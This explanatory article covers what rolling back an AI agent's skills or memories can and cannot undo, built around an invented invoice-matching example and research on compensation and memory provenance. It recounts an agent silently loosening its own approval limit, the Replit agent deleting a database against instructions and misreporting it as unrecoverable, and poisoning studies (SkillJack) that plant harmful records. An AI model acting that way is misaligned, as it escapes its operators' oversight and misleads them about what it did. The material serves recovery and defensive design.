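# What rolling back an AI agent's learned skill or memory can and cannot undo

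## What a rollback of a skill or memory changes

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called the harness, that gives it tools, chooses what text the model sees and runs its steps one after another. Many agents also keep text between sessions, such as instructions for recurring jobs, facts about a customer or notes on a past mistake. Often the agent writes this text itself, after a user corrects it or after it reviews its own work. When the text proves faulty, the people who run the agent can often roll it back, which means making an earlier version current again, much as programmers do with source code. A rollback changes what the agent will read from then on, but it doesn't undo what the agent did, wrote or passed on while the faulty version was in use, so most of the cleanup may still remain.

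Skills change quickly, and agents make a good share of the changes. *Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the revision histories of 3,159 skills from 856 code repositories and found a median gap of under three days between versions. Of the commits (saved sets of changes) that revised a skill, 37.6% carried the signature of an AI agent or a bot, compared with 40.5% of other commits in the same repositories. Agents therefore seem about as involved in revising skills as in other work there, but a signature does not show how much a person directed the change.

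### How the text reaches the model

A skill is a stored set of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task needs them. The AI company Anthropic introduced a format in which a skill is a folder built around a file named SKILL.md. In *VCE-Skill*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) write a skill as $s = \langle m, C \rangle$, where $m$ is the metadata, including a name and a description, and $C$ is the set of components. The components are the required instructions and optional extras such as scripts, templates and reference documents.

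These parts load in stages. At first, the model's context contains only $m$ for each available skill. When a task fits one of the descriptions, the agent loads that skill's instructions, then opens its other components as needed. Gumloop, which provides a platform for businesses to build agents, gives the example of a user who asks for an outreach email. The agent scans the descriptions, finds the outreach playbook and reads it in full, without opening the other attached skills.

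An instruction file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, holds standing directions for a project. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that the body of a skill enters the context only when the agent uses the skill, while the content of CLAUDE.md is loaded whether or not a task needs it.

A memory store holds the notes, facts and summaries that an agent retrieves in later sessions. Typically, a program condenses past conversations into short records. A search later finds the records relevant to the current task, and the harness adds them to what the model reads. Here, "entry" means any single skill, instruction or memory that the agent keeps between sessions.

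All of this text ends up in the context, the text the model has before it when it produces its next output. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry lasting state, lists this as an advantage because the agent can adapt by accumulating and reusing experience, without retraining. There is an exception, partly because researchers use the word "skill" in different ways. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) finds six senses of the word in the research literature, and one of them covers adapters, small sets of additional weights trained for a purpose. Going back to an earlier adapter means swapping weights rather than restoring text.

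The text affects the agent only through its context, so a restored version has no effect until it is loaded. An instruction file normally loads at the start of the next session. A skill loads the next time the agent opens it, and a memory loads the next time a search returns it.

### An invoice agent

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to check suppliers' invoices against its purchase orders. The agent's matching skill passes an invoice if its price is within 0.5% of the ordered price. On 1 March the agent edits the skill to raise the limit to 5%. An invoice for €1,040 on an order of €1,000 now passes, though it would have been stopped before the edit.

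By 12 March the agent has handled 400 invoices. For 370 of them, either limit gives the same result. The other 30 passed only because of the new limit. The company has paid 22 of those, and 8 are waiting in the payment queue. Over the same days the agent has written 40 lasting entries. Six of these are derived entries, which the agent wrote with the help of another entry, in this case the edited skill. On 5 March a purchasing agent elsewhere in the company copied the skill for its own use. On 12 March somebody notices the 5% limit and reverts the edit.

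### The rollback, step by step

*EASE* (2026), a paper on agents that curate their own skills, defines a rollback as removing an added skill, restoring the previous version of a modified one, or reinstating a deleted one. The change to the matching skill is a modification. Suppose the text with 0.5% is version 7 and the text with 5% is version 8.

On Gumloop, an employee with permission to edit the skill would open its version history, select version 7, choose "Restore" and confirm. The platform then saves the content of version 7 as version 9, the new latest version, and labels it "Restored from version 7" in the history. Other products work the same way. Atlan's *Skill versions* describes a restore that creates a new live version and erases nothing. Dema's *Yesterday's version is one click away* (2026) adds that a user can undo a revert, and that each version keeps its own uploaded files,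 so old instructions do not come back alongside newer attachments.

A store can also change which version is current without changing the list of versions. *Versions*, a page in OpenAI's programming reference, describes skill versions that can't be altered after creation and a setting that makes one of them the default. In such a store, a rollback could move the default from version 8 back to version 7.

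Both arrangements keep the faulty text on file, as they should, because anyone investigating why an invoice passed on 6 March needs the exact wording the agent had that day. Atlan recommends its version history for this purpose, since a user can compare the record of a run with the source that was live at the time, even after a newer version has replaced that source.

When the next invoice arrives, the agent finds the matching skill by its description and loads the instructions. The limit it reads is 0.5%.

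### What the rollback guarantees

Write $c(e,t)$ for the version of entry $e$ that the store treats as current at time $t$. A load at time $t$ puts the text of $c(e,t)$ into the context. A rollback at time $r$ to version $v$ sets

$$c(e,t) = v \quad \text{for all } t \ge r, \text{ until the next edit of } e.$$

Hence every later load of $e$ from this store yields the text of $v$, as long as nobody edits the entry again. The rollback does not change what was loaded before $r$, so a session that opened the skill on the morning of 12 March may still have the 5% in its context. It also does not change other stores, such as the separate copy that the purchasing agent reads. Some systems spread a single store over several machines. *MindMemOS* (2026), for example, keeps a chain of versions for each skill in a cloud service, and a program on the user's side synchronises with it. In such systems,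 a rollback takes effect everywhere only once it has reached every machine.

After a rollback, the agent may make the same edit again. The invoice agent raised the limit once, presumably because something in its work suggested that 0.5% was too strict. If that evidence is still available on 13 March and the agent is still allowed to edit its skills, it can raise the limit again. *SkillClaw* (2026) describes a system that improves skills from the experience of many users. Before each edit, the system saves a snapshot of SKILL.md and a file of the sessions and feedback behind the change, and the editing agent must read the whole history before it changes the skill. The stated aim is to stop agents from undoing earlier improvements. The same record could stop an agent from reintroducing a known mistake, provided that someone writes down why the rollback happened. A blunter remedy is to stop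 the agent from editing skills at all, which Gumloop allows for all of an agent's skills at once.

### From the old text to the old behaviour

The guarantee covers only the text, and a language model does not follow text as reliably as a program follows its code. How much of the old behaviour comes back with the old version therefore has to be measured. Wang and colleagues did not study rollbacks, but one of their experiments compared old and new versions of real skills, and going from new to old is close to a rollback. The new versions included rules that maintainers had added, each naming a command, path or identifier. The researchers gave models requests that called for one of these rules, along with either the old or the new version of the skill, and used a string check to test whether the answer used the required command or path. Averaged over 16 open-weight models, compliance was about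 25% with the old version and about 66% with the new one.

A model that goes back to the old text still acts in line with the withdrawn rule about a quarter of the time. Most of this is because the old skill already contained the command or path in question, as it did in 107 of the 300 cases. Where it did not, compliance was only 5%. In a fresh context, then, the old text brings back nearly all of the old behaviour, at least for rules of this type. A numerical limit on price differences may behave differently, and the test used single answers rather than days of work.

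The same study also found that when maintainers deleted a rule, compliance fell by 27 to 33 percentage points on each of eight models. The drop was 58 points where another rule had replaced the deleted one, but only 12 where the deleted line was a duplicate, because the rule was still present elsewhere. These last two figures rest on about two dozen cases each. Duplicates matter for rollbacks because 29% of the commits that revised a skill also changed an instruction file or some other part of the harness's configuration, compared with 10% of other commits. Much of that gap comes from the size of the commits. Among commits of similar size in the same repository, the figures are 23.0% and 18.5%. If the invoice agent had also written "accept differences up to 5%" into its instruction file on 1 March, restoring the skill would leave the agent with two contradictory limits.

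The agent must also open the skill for either version to have any effect, so restoring the 0.5% does nothing for an agent that never opens it. Wang and colleagues ran four agents on practical tasks in a sealed test environment. With the skill already in the context, the new version raised the share of runs with the required action by 16 to 36 percentage points. When the agents had to load the skill themselves, about half of that gain remained.

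### Operations that resemble a rollback

People use "undo" loosely for several operations that leave the company in quite different positions.

| Operation | What it does | In the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Makes an earlier version of an entry current | The matching skill returns to 0.5% |
| Deletion | Removes an entry and puts nothing in its place | The agent has no matching skill and must improvise a limit |
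| Correction | Replaces the faulty text with a newly written one | An employee writes a rule with a limit of 1% |
| Restoring the whole agent | Brings back everything that a saved copy of the agent holds | A copy from 28 February returns, without any of the 40 entries written since |
| Compensating action | Offsets an earlier action that nobody can erase | The company asks a supplier to refund an overcharge |

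Rollback is also related to rejecting an edit before it takes effect. In the usual loop for self-improving skills, as Chen and colleagues describe it, the agent runs tasks with the current skill $s_t$, a program uses the results to propose a candidate $\tilde{s}_{t+1}$, and the candidate replaces $s_t$ only if it passes a set of validation cases. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) reports a related design in a system called Memento-Skills, which combines unit tests (small automatic checks) with a rollback step. If the tests catch a fault before the agent does any real work with the new text, there is little or nothing to clean up. The matching skill, by contrast, was in use for eleven days. If the agent had been set up to compare the new limit with the company's payment policy, it might have caught the edit on 1 March.

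### How rare rollback is

Rollback gets little attention in the research literature. In a June 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues sorted 435 works by the operations each one covers. Retrieval came up in 269 and writing in 200. Only 27, or about 6%, had any mechanism for rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

The paper presents these numbers as scoping estimates, not a census. Most of its search rounds targeted subjects such as rollback and deletion, which makes it less likely that the search missed relevant work by looking in the wrong places. A bigger problem is that the paper defines rollback more broadly than the table does. Its count includes systems that revert a stored record, compensate for a half-finished workflow, or undo an outside effect such as a payment. According to the paper, the total probably understates how many systems can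 revert a record and almost certainly overstates how many can undo a payment. The 27 works are therefore weak evidence about how many agents have a restore function, but better evidence that few researchers have studied what happens after a restore.

Restore buttons are no longer unusual in commercial products, though some products have added them only recently. Workato's *Skill version management* describes a full history with authors, times, side-by-side comparison and rollback. Gumloop's *Skills Don't Have Version History* (2026), a support article last updated on 7 April, warned customers that updating a skill overwrote it and deleted the old files, with no history and no undo. A customer who had downloaded a copy beforehand could upload it again. One who was still in the conversation where the edit was made could ask the agent to put the old text back, which the article described as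 a best effort without guarantee. This amounts to a correction, since the model rewrites the text and nobody has the original to compare it with. Under those conditions, the company in the invoice case would have had no 0.5% version to restore on 12 March unless someone had saved one before the edit.

The April warning no longer holds. Gumloop's *Changelog* lists restoring older skill versions as a feature of release 13.2.0. The entry has no date but is from autumn 2026.

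## Files, payments and decisions already made with the faulty version

On the afternoon of 12 March, the matching skill's limit is back at 0.5%, but 400 invoices have already gone through under the 5% limit. The results are now in the company's records, in suppliers' bank accounts and inboxes, and in the work of colleagues who saw an approval and acted on it. The company has to find the affected work and then decide, for each item, whether it can restore the earlier state, can only offset the effect, or must accept it.

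### Finding the affected runs

A run counts as exposed if the agent loaded version 8 during it. These runs can be listed only if the harness logs the exact version of every entry it puts into the context. Dates are a poor substitute because a session keeps the text it has already loaded. A session that began on 1 March before the edit may have kept using the 0.5% limit all afternoon.

Exposure does not mean that anything came out differently. Let $x_r$ be the invoice and the purchase order as they stood on the day of run $r$, let $y_r$ be the outcome on record, and let $f_7(x_r)$ be the outcome under the rule in version 7. The exposed runs $E$ and the changed outcomes $C$ are

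$$E = \{r : \text{run } r \text{ loaded version 8}\}, \qquad C = \{r \in E : y_r \neq f_7(x_r)\}.$$

In the example, $E$ has 400 members and $C$ has 30. With an invoice price $p$ and an ordered price $q$, version 7 passes the invoice if $|p-q|/q \le 0.005$ and version 8 passes it if $|p-q|/q \le 0.05$, so $C$ holds the invoices between the two limits. The €1,040 invoice, with a difference of 0.04, is in $C$. Because $f_7$ is plain arithmetic, a spreadsheet can do the whole comparison without a language model, provided that the company kept the order prices of the time. If somebody has amended an order since, today's price gives the wrong answer.

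The other 370 runs also need a quick check. If the agent wrote to a supplier that the company tolerates differences of up to 5%, that email is a faulty artifact (something the agent produced while using an entry), even though the invoice would have passed either way. A run that read one of the six derived entries but didn't open the skill is missing from $E$.

Many skills contain no formula. If the rule were "query any invoice that looks unusual", the company would have to give the model the old text and the old inputs and rerun the task with the payment tools disconnected. A single repeat is weak evidence. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that rounding in the hardware makes models produce different text from one run to the next even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove random choice. The company can allow for this by repeating each case several times with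 both versions. If version 8 contradicted its own recorded outcome in 3% of repeats, a 3% disagreement with version 7 would be no evidence that the edit changed anything.

The search is easier if every side effect includes a reference to the records that justified it, as Ding and colleagues recommend. Anyone who later finds a bad record then has a bounded list of things to put right. The invoice agent could do this by stamping each payment order with the skill version it used, such as "matching skill, version 8".

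### Restorable, compensable, irreversible

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades agents' tool calls by what it would take to recover from them, on a five-level scale that starts with calls that change nothing. Three classes are enough for most of the cleanup.

An effect is restorable if the exact earlier state can be brought back. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions. The earlier state must have been recorded in full, whoever undoes the change must already be able to write that state back without help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A file under version control usually qualifies while it stays inside the company. An audit log alone meets only the first condition, and only if it records the full earlier content.

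An effect is compensable if a known further action leads to a state that the affected party accepts as equivalent, and the money or effort this takes is limited and knowable. The usual example is a payment that the recipient will refund.

The remaining effects are irreversible. If the agent emails a password to a supplier, the company can and should change it, but the supplier has still seen it and may have used it before then. A message that somebody has read also can't be undone, at least if the harm lies in what the reader now knows.

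Researchers classify the same actions differently. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call a sent email compensable, since a correction can follow, and a settled financial transaction irreversible. *Atomix* (2026) describes a system that treats refundable purchases as reversible at a cost, and emails and transfers as irreversible. *CoAgent* (2026) classifies both external mail and payments as unrecoverable. Much of the disagreement seems to come from considering different consequences of the same action. A correction can repair a false belief but not a disclosure. A payment can be recovered if the recipient cooperates, and Waghmare and Sufi have a separate class, "hard to recover", for cases that depend on a human or an outside process. The class therefore depends on the particular effect and its circumstances, and can't be determined from the tool's name alone.

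Waghmare and Sufi's own ratings show how easily such labels change. Their registry covers 536 tools and labels 31 of them restorable, 18 compensable and 115 irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 that included all 31 restorable tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry and 67 were more pessimistic. He rated only 2 tools restorable. Because Sufi is a co-author and saw the AI's suggestions, his review can't show which set of labels is right, but it does suggest that a company should be slow to assume that something is restorable.

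### Restoring a file can erase later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested ways to undo an agent's mistake after other people have kept working. They took small text files, applied an agent's edit, added a later legitimate edit and then tried three methods. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the later edit every time. A guarded restore, which goes ahead only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did, left the file as it was. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when the two were in separate paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the conflict for a person to resolve.

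Similar losses occurred in databases and code repositories. In one test, an agent created a table, somebody added a row to it, and the undo then deleted the table, including that row. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. In another test, a contributor had saved a commit on top of the agent's. The usual command for going back one commit removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. These were synthetic cases, chosen to probe particular claims, and each ran on only two or four test files. They show that the failures happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

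Suppose the invoice agent wrote a reconciliation file on 4 March and an accountant then added notes to it for a week. Restoring the copy from 3 March would remove the accountant's notes along with the agent's faulty lines. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery check has to measure both whether the mistaken effect is gone and whether later legitimate changes survive.

### The Replit deletion

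In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reported his claim that the tool had deleted a database despite his instructions not to change any code without permission. As far as the accounts show, no learned skill was at fault, but the case is useful because of what people were told about undoing the deletion.

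In posts of 18 July reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit had assured him its rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed all the database versions. He then reported, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The assurance had come from the agent. Vanlightly, an engineer, writes on his blog that the AI told Lemkin the data was gone forever, and that Lemkin went against this advice and got it back.

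So the agent described a recoverable loss as irreversible. Replit's own quick-start guide, quoted by The Stack, states that a rollback returns the application to an earlier checkpoint and also reverts database changes. The platform's documentation or an actual rollback attempt is better evidence of what can be recovered than an agent's statement, which is generated text like any other. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* still repeated the first version of the story, describing Lemkin as unable to roll back the changes, although his own post contradicts this.

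According to the same guide, a rollback discards everything after the checkpoint, including the user's own edits and the conversation with the agent, so recovering the data could also erase later work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, also promised Lemkin a refund, according to California Insider, a compensating action that does not change the database. Masad later announced safeguards, including automatic separation of development and production databases and a mode in which the agent can plan without touching the code (Fortune, 2025).

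### Why compensation is not undoing

The idea of compensation comes from databases. A database normally treats a group of changes as one transaction, which either takes effect completely or leaves no trace. This works badly for jobs that last hours or days, because other work has to wait or has to go down with the job when it fails. In "Sagas" (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed to break such a job into smaller transactions $T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n$ and to give each one a compensating transaction $C_i$. If the job fails after step $k$, the full sequence of events is

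$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_k, C_k, \dots, C_2, C_1.$$

For example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but then can't find a car, so it cancels the hotel and then the flight. Each booking took effect as soon as it was made, so until it was cancelled, other people could see it, and another traveller may have missed out on the seat.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) includes in its scope transactions that were "committed erroneously", where the system detected no problem at the time and the reason to undo them emerged later. The 22 payments fit this description. The paper describes compensation as undoing a transaction according to its meaning, without physically restoring the old state. Compensation guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the one the system would have reached had the transaction never happened.

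Their example is a customer who returns goods. The shop may give a full refund or store credit, depending on its policy. The sale may also have led the shop to order replacement stock and add the customer to a mailing list. The refund does not automatically reverse these actions, so someone has to decide whether to cancel the order and whether to keep the name on the list.

Korth and colleagues judge a compensation by comparing the actual outcome with the outcome of a hypothetical history without the faulty transaction $T$. Let $S$ be the state before $T$, $X$ the history that contains $T$, its compensation and the dependent transactions, and $Y$ a history of the dependent transactions alone. The two outcomes are the states $X(S)$ and $Y(S)$.

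Under the old rule, the agent would have stopped the €1,040 invoice, someone would have queried the price, and the company might have paid €1,000 a week later. Instead, it paid €1,040 and then got €40 back. The bank balance is the same either way, but the ledger has an extra entry, any report drawn up between the payment and the refund shows the wrong cost, and the supplier has learned that a 4% increase can go through without a question.

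Compensation also needs to be written for each business. Microsoft's programming guidance *Compensating Transaction Pattern* warns that the logic does not generalise easily. It advises making each compensating step idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. If the program requesting the refunds crashes after the ninth supplier, the company can then restart it without billing the first nine again.

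### Compensation for agents' tool calls

Several groups have adapted the saga idea to agents. Because an agent chooses its steps as it goes, programmers have no fixed list of steps to write compensations for. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) handles recovery outside the model's own reasoning. A program intercepts and logs every tool call. When a call fails, the program retries it, then looks for an alternative tool. If neither works, it goes backwards through the log and calls the compensating tool for each completed step. For example, it compensates for `book_flight` by calling `cancel_flight` with the confirmation number from the original result. Developers can declare these pairs of tools in advance, and a language model proposes any pairs they haven't declared.

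The results are encouraging for easy cases but poor for the test most like a large cleanup. In that test, the agent books flights for three people, the third booking always fails, and the agent must cancel the first two. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC succeeded in two of three runs, an ordinary agent in none, and SagaLLM, an earlier system that uses a language model to plan its compensations, in one. The comparison with SagaLLM is shaky because Perera and colleagues had to repair its published code to run it. With the stronger GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but these results don't justify letting an agent handle 22 refunds unsupervised.

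A gap that matters more for the invoice case is that RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it finds no compensation for it. Perera and colleagues chose this so that harmless calls, such as printing a line of text, would not raise errors, and they acknowledge the problem. If a payment tool had no registered refund, the rollback would leave its payments in place without raising an error. RAC also compensates everything in its log, because it is designed to respond to a failure during a job. On 12 March nothing has failed, and the company wants to reverse at most 30 of the 400 outcomes.

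The tools in *CoAgent* save what an undo will need before they act. Each tool has a part that prepares, a part that executes and a part that reverses. Before a tool deletes a database, for example, the preparing part copies its structure and contents. The system deletes the copy once the agent's session commits, meaning its results become final. This is sensible for conflicts between agents working at the same time, but if a fault took eleven days to surface, the copies would already be gone. For faults in learned text, a system has to keep the copies for longer than it usually takes to discover the fault.

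### The output commit problem

Systems made of many communicating computers have the same limit. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) describes how such a system saves checkpoints and returns to one after a crash. The outside world, meaning everything that cannot roll back, does not return with it. A cash machine, for example, can't recover the money it has dispensed. Before the system sends any output to the outside world, it must therefore make sure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails afterwards. Elnozahy and colleagues call this the output commit problem and credit the term to Strom and Yemini (1985).

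The classic remedy is to write enough to permanent storage before releasing the output, which delays it. After a crash, the system can then return to a state that is consistent with the outputs it has already released. This helps less with a faulty skill, because the company wants to return to a state in which the agent never used the 5% limit, and no log can make that state consistent with 22 payments that have left the bank. Restoring the whole agent to an earlier date would not help either, and could make it pay again. Before release, the company has to choose between holding the output until it has checked the rule behind it and releasing the output and accepting the risk.

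*Atomix*, a system for agents, runs file edits and database writes immediately and compensates for them if the job fails, but it holds emails and transfers at the tool until the job commits. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has operators classify actions in advance as compensable, partly compensable or not compensable, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. Zhai and colleagues argue that once an agent has acted, no better planner or model can remove the cost of a compensable action or the loss from an irreversible one. Their proof follows directly from the definitions, so it adds no evidence, but it correctly suggests improving the tools and the order of the steps.

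The system has to hold output until the rule behind it has been accepted. Holding it only until the end of a job would not have helped the invoice company, because the agent followed its faulty instructions and each run ended normally. *MemTX* (2026) comes closer to what is needed. In its running example, the system blocks a refund until the agent has committed the belief that the customer is eligible. The company could likewise hold every payment that relies on version 8 until a person has approved the skill edit.

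A fixed delay is cruder and needs no judgement about rules. Let $N(t)$ be the number of affected invoices that the agent has approved by time $t$, let $d$ be the time of discovery, and suppose that every payment waits for a period $H$. The number of affected payments that have gone out by $d$ is

$$N(d - H).$$

With $H$ set to the eleven days between the edit and its discovery, this is zero, and all 30 faulty invoices would still be in the queue. The 370 sound ones would also have waited. That delay costs very little if invoices fall due after 30 days, but it may cost more than the overcharges if suppliers offer a discount for prompt payment.

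Asking a person each time produces many requests, even when the runs are harmless. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded runs through a gate that requires approval for anything worse than restorable, and counted 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per run. People who face that many requests may stop reading them, but the replay did not test this.

### Decisions

A decision differs from a payment because other people act on it. After the agent marked an invoice as approved, a buyer may have told the supplier that the new price was fine, and a budget officer may have raised the year's forecast. These are dependent actions in the sense of Korth and colleagues. Neither changing the status back to "unapproved" nor getting a refund undoes these actions. Someone has to tell the buyer and the budget officer, who must then decide what to do about their own work.

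A decision that came from a faulty rule may still be right. The 5% limit let 30 invoices through without the check they should have had, but not all 30 prices were necessarily wrong. If a buyer agreed to a 4% increase in February, the company owes €1,040, and demanding €40 back would be a new mistake.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent's own conclusions. Its repair method keeps a conclusion that drew on a faulty memory if a source unaffected by the fault also supports it. The test is deliberately lenient, so a plan that sets a destination and a budget survives even if a sound source supports only the destination. For payments, the company should be stricter and check whether the independent evidence covers the whole difference, since an agreed increase of 2% does not justify a price that is 4% higher.

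### The 22 payments and the 8 queued invoices

Suppose that the company checks all 30 invoices against its correspondence and asks suppliers about the overcharges. It might find this:

| Invoices | Number | Class | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queued, supplier not yet informed | 6 | Restorable | Sets the status back and matches them again at 0.5% |
| Queued, supplier told to expect payment | 2 | Restorable in the queue; the notice is compensable | Withdraws the payment and sends a correction |
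| Paid, supplier agrees to repay or credit the difference | 16 | Compensable | Takes the refund and corrects the ledger |
| Paid, company had agreed to the higher price | 5 | Nothing to reverse | Files the agreement with the invoice |
| Paid, supplier bankrupt with nothing left to repay | 1 | Irreversible | Records a loss |

The 16 refunds depend on the suppliers agreeing to them. If a supplier refuses, its invoice belongs in the last row of the table or goes to a dispute, which may cost more than the overcharge.

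The agent has already approved the 8 invoices in the queue, so the payment system will pay them on schedule even after the skill is back at 0.5%. In its guide to sagas, Microsoft calls the point of no return a "pivot", and for these invoices the pivot is the transfer. The company should therefore stop the queue before it does anything else, including this analysis and the rollback.

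## Lessons the agent drew from the faulty version

The company has stopped the payment queue and restored the old limit, but the agent had already spent eleven days learning from its own approvals. Its notes from that time include the derived entries, which drew on version 8 of the matching skill. Unlike the exact copy that the purchasing agent took on 5 March, these entries are new texts with their own names and histories, and the rollback does not change them.

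### From a result to a rule

Suppose three of the six derived entries concern one supplier, Halden. Between 2 and 9 March, Halden sent five invoices priced 1% to 4% above the order, and the agent passed all five.

| Step | Text the agent keeps | What still points to the 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Stores each result | "Halden invoice 3.1% above order. Approved, matching skill version 8." | The version number |
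| Summarises the results | "Five Halden invoices were 1–4% above the order. All approved." | Only the word "approved" |
| Generalises | "Small price differences from Halden are normal." | Nothing |
| Merges the rule into its supplier-query skill | "Do not query differences that are normal for a supplier, such as Halden's." | Nothing |

The link breaks at the summary, because summaries leave out details and a version number looks like one. Without the version number, the five approvals seem to be evidence about Halden, when they were evidence about the limit. The next step drops the approvals too. The last step widens the claim, because "such as" could lead the agent to treat other suppliers the same way.

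On 13 March another Halden invoice arrives, 4% above the order. The restored matching skill stops it. The agent then opens the supplier-query skill to decide what to ask, reads that Halden's differences are normal, and clears the invoice without asking anything. The outcome is the same as under the 5% limit, although no instruction that the agent loads still mentions "5%".

A harness could preserve the link by recording which entries the agent had in its context while it worked. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, define this record precisely. Let $P(m)$ be the set of stored lessons and skills that were in the context when the agent produced run record $m$. A new lesson $s$ that the agent draws from a set of records $H$ then inherits

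$$P(s) = \bigcup_{m \in H} P(m).$$

For the Halden summary, $H$ contains the five runs, all of which loaded version 8, so version 8 is in $P(s)$. This does not show that version 8 caused what the summary says, because $P(s)$ also contains every other entry loaded in those runs, whether or not it had an effect.

Asking the agent to cite its sources is a poorer substitute. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 memories that existing systems had written from long conversations. The systems' own citations were insufficient to support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51.0% in the other. When the researchers added up to 12 more passages from the earlier conversation, about 60% of these memories had enough support. Someone who followed only the citations during cleanup would therefore miss many of the sources. Models produced most of the study's labels, though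 human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample.

About a fifth of all the memories still lacked support after the wider search. In one case, a woman had said that she hoped to found a sports academy and, elsewhere, that her friends were supportive. The stored memory was that she was building the academy with their support. It recorded her hope as fact and applied her general remark about her friends to the academy, much as "approved" became "normal" in the Halden note.

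### Why the new text looks trustworthy

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls the removal of information about an entry's source or derivation "provenance loss". The claim may survive word for word, but the entry no longer shows whether it began as an observation, somebody's preference, a guess by the model or an authorised policy. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same loss for text from web pages and emails, which may no longer be marked as untrusted once an agent has condensed it into a memory. The Halden note involves no outsider, but it has the same problem because it is stored in the same place and format as a rule that the finance director dictated.

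Rereading the note can't settle which of the two it is. If two notes have identical wording, but one is based on a supplier contract and the other on five faulty approvals, any check that reads only the wording will return the same result for both. Liu and Zhao prove a closely related result, that a verifier gives two memories the same score if it has no access to the one relation in which they differ. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) builds test cases on a similar principle, keeping the claim and the later task fixed and varying only the authority of the source. When the agent writes a note, it therefore has to save what the note is based on.

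Rewriting also removes signs of doubt. Liu and Zhao measured how often an event's recorded status changed, for example from planned to completed, as memories went through repeated rounds of extraction and merging. When a Gemma model wrote the memories, the share of events with a changed status rose from 15.8% at extraction to 78.1% by round four. With a Qwen model, it rose from 12.0% to 92.6%. The set of memories and other settings varied between rounds, so rewriting alone may not have caused the whole increase.

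A second model that reviews each memory before storage seems to be a weak safeguard. Of 78 memories that the history did not support, the three reviewing models let through 59% to 90%, depending on the model and how much history it could see.

### Whether the note should stay

A lesson the agent learned from a faulty skill may repeat the fault, depend on the fault without repeating it, or be true regardless of where it came from. The Halden note could be any of these, and we can't tell which from its wording.

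If the agent takes "small" to mean anything up to 5%, the note restates the withdrawn rule and the company has to delete it. To find out, the company can disconnect the payment tools and give the agent test invoices from Halden at 0.4%, 2%, 4% and 6% above the order, first with the note and then without it. If the 2% and 4% invoices pass only with the note and the 6% invoice never passes, the agent is still applying the old limit because of the note.

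Probably more often, "small" has no specific meaning, and the agent wrote the note because five invoices had passed. Searching the store for "5%" would not find the note. Let $E$ be all the evidence for a lesson, and $F$ the part that exists only because of the faulty version. The lesson depends on the fault if $E$ supports it but $E \setminus F$ does not.

$F$ includes the five approvals but not the five prices, because Halden would have sent those invoices under either limit. The evidence outside $F$ therefore supports "Halden often bills above the order price" but not "and that is acceptable". The word "normal" covers both claims, but the company could keep the first and delete the second. Even the first is a little doubtful, because Halden may have noticed that nobody questioned its invoice of 2 March and charged more on the next four. In that case, the fault helped to create the pattern.

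The note may also be right, as some of the payments were. If a buyer had agreed that Halden could add up to 4% for freight, deleting the note would only cause needless queries. It would be better to rewrite the note to cite the agreement as its source and set 4% as its limit.

Deleting all six derived entries would be simpler, but losing a valid lesson can do as much harm as keeping a false one. Liu and Zhao gave models questions along with a correct memory, a distorted one or none. Compared with the correct memory, the distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and having none raised it by 93 to 99.5 points. The second figure comes from questions that could hardly be answered without the missing information, so it overstates the harm of deleting an average note.

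### Removing the source leaves its descendants

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou spell out what a deletion does. Let $S$ be the store of lessons, $D$ the entries in it that descend from a faulty entry $s_0$, and $M$ the records of past runs. Deleting a set $R$ of lessons gives

$$S^{+} = S \setminus R, \qquad D^{+} = D \setminus R, \qquad M^{+} = M.$$

If $R$ contains only $s_0$, then by definition the rollback leaves $D$ and the run records unchanged. The agent can draw the same lesson from those records again.

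Two security studies have measured how much of the behaviour survives. In *SkillJack* (2026), Ying, Wu and colleagues tested an agent that turns records of earlier tasks into skills. They placed harmful records among the others and let the agent derive skills from them. In 25 matched tasks, the agent selected a derived skill that broke the safety policy 10 times (40%). After the researchers deleted the source records and repeated the same tasks, it did so 8 times (32%), so 80% of the effect survived.

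The deletion didn't touch the derived skills, so the difference of two tasks may just be variation in which skills the system picked. The test used a single model, and it scored the selected skill with a pattern search and a model's judgement, without carrying out any real action. The 80% is therefore rough. It is less surprising that most of the effect survived, since the skills were still there.

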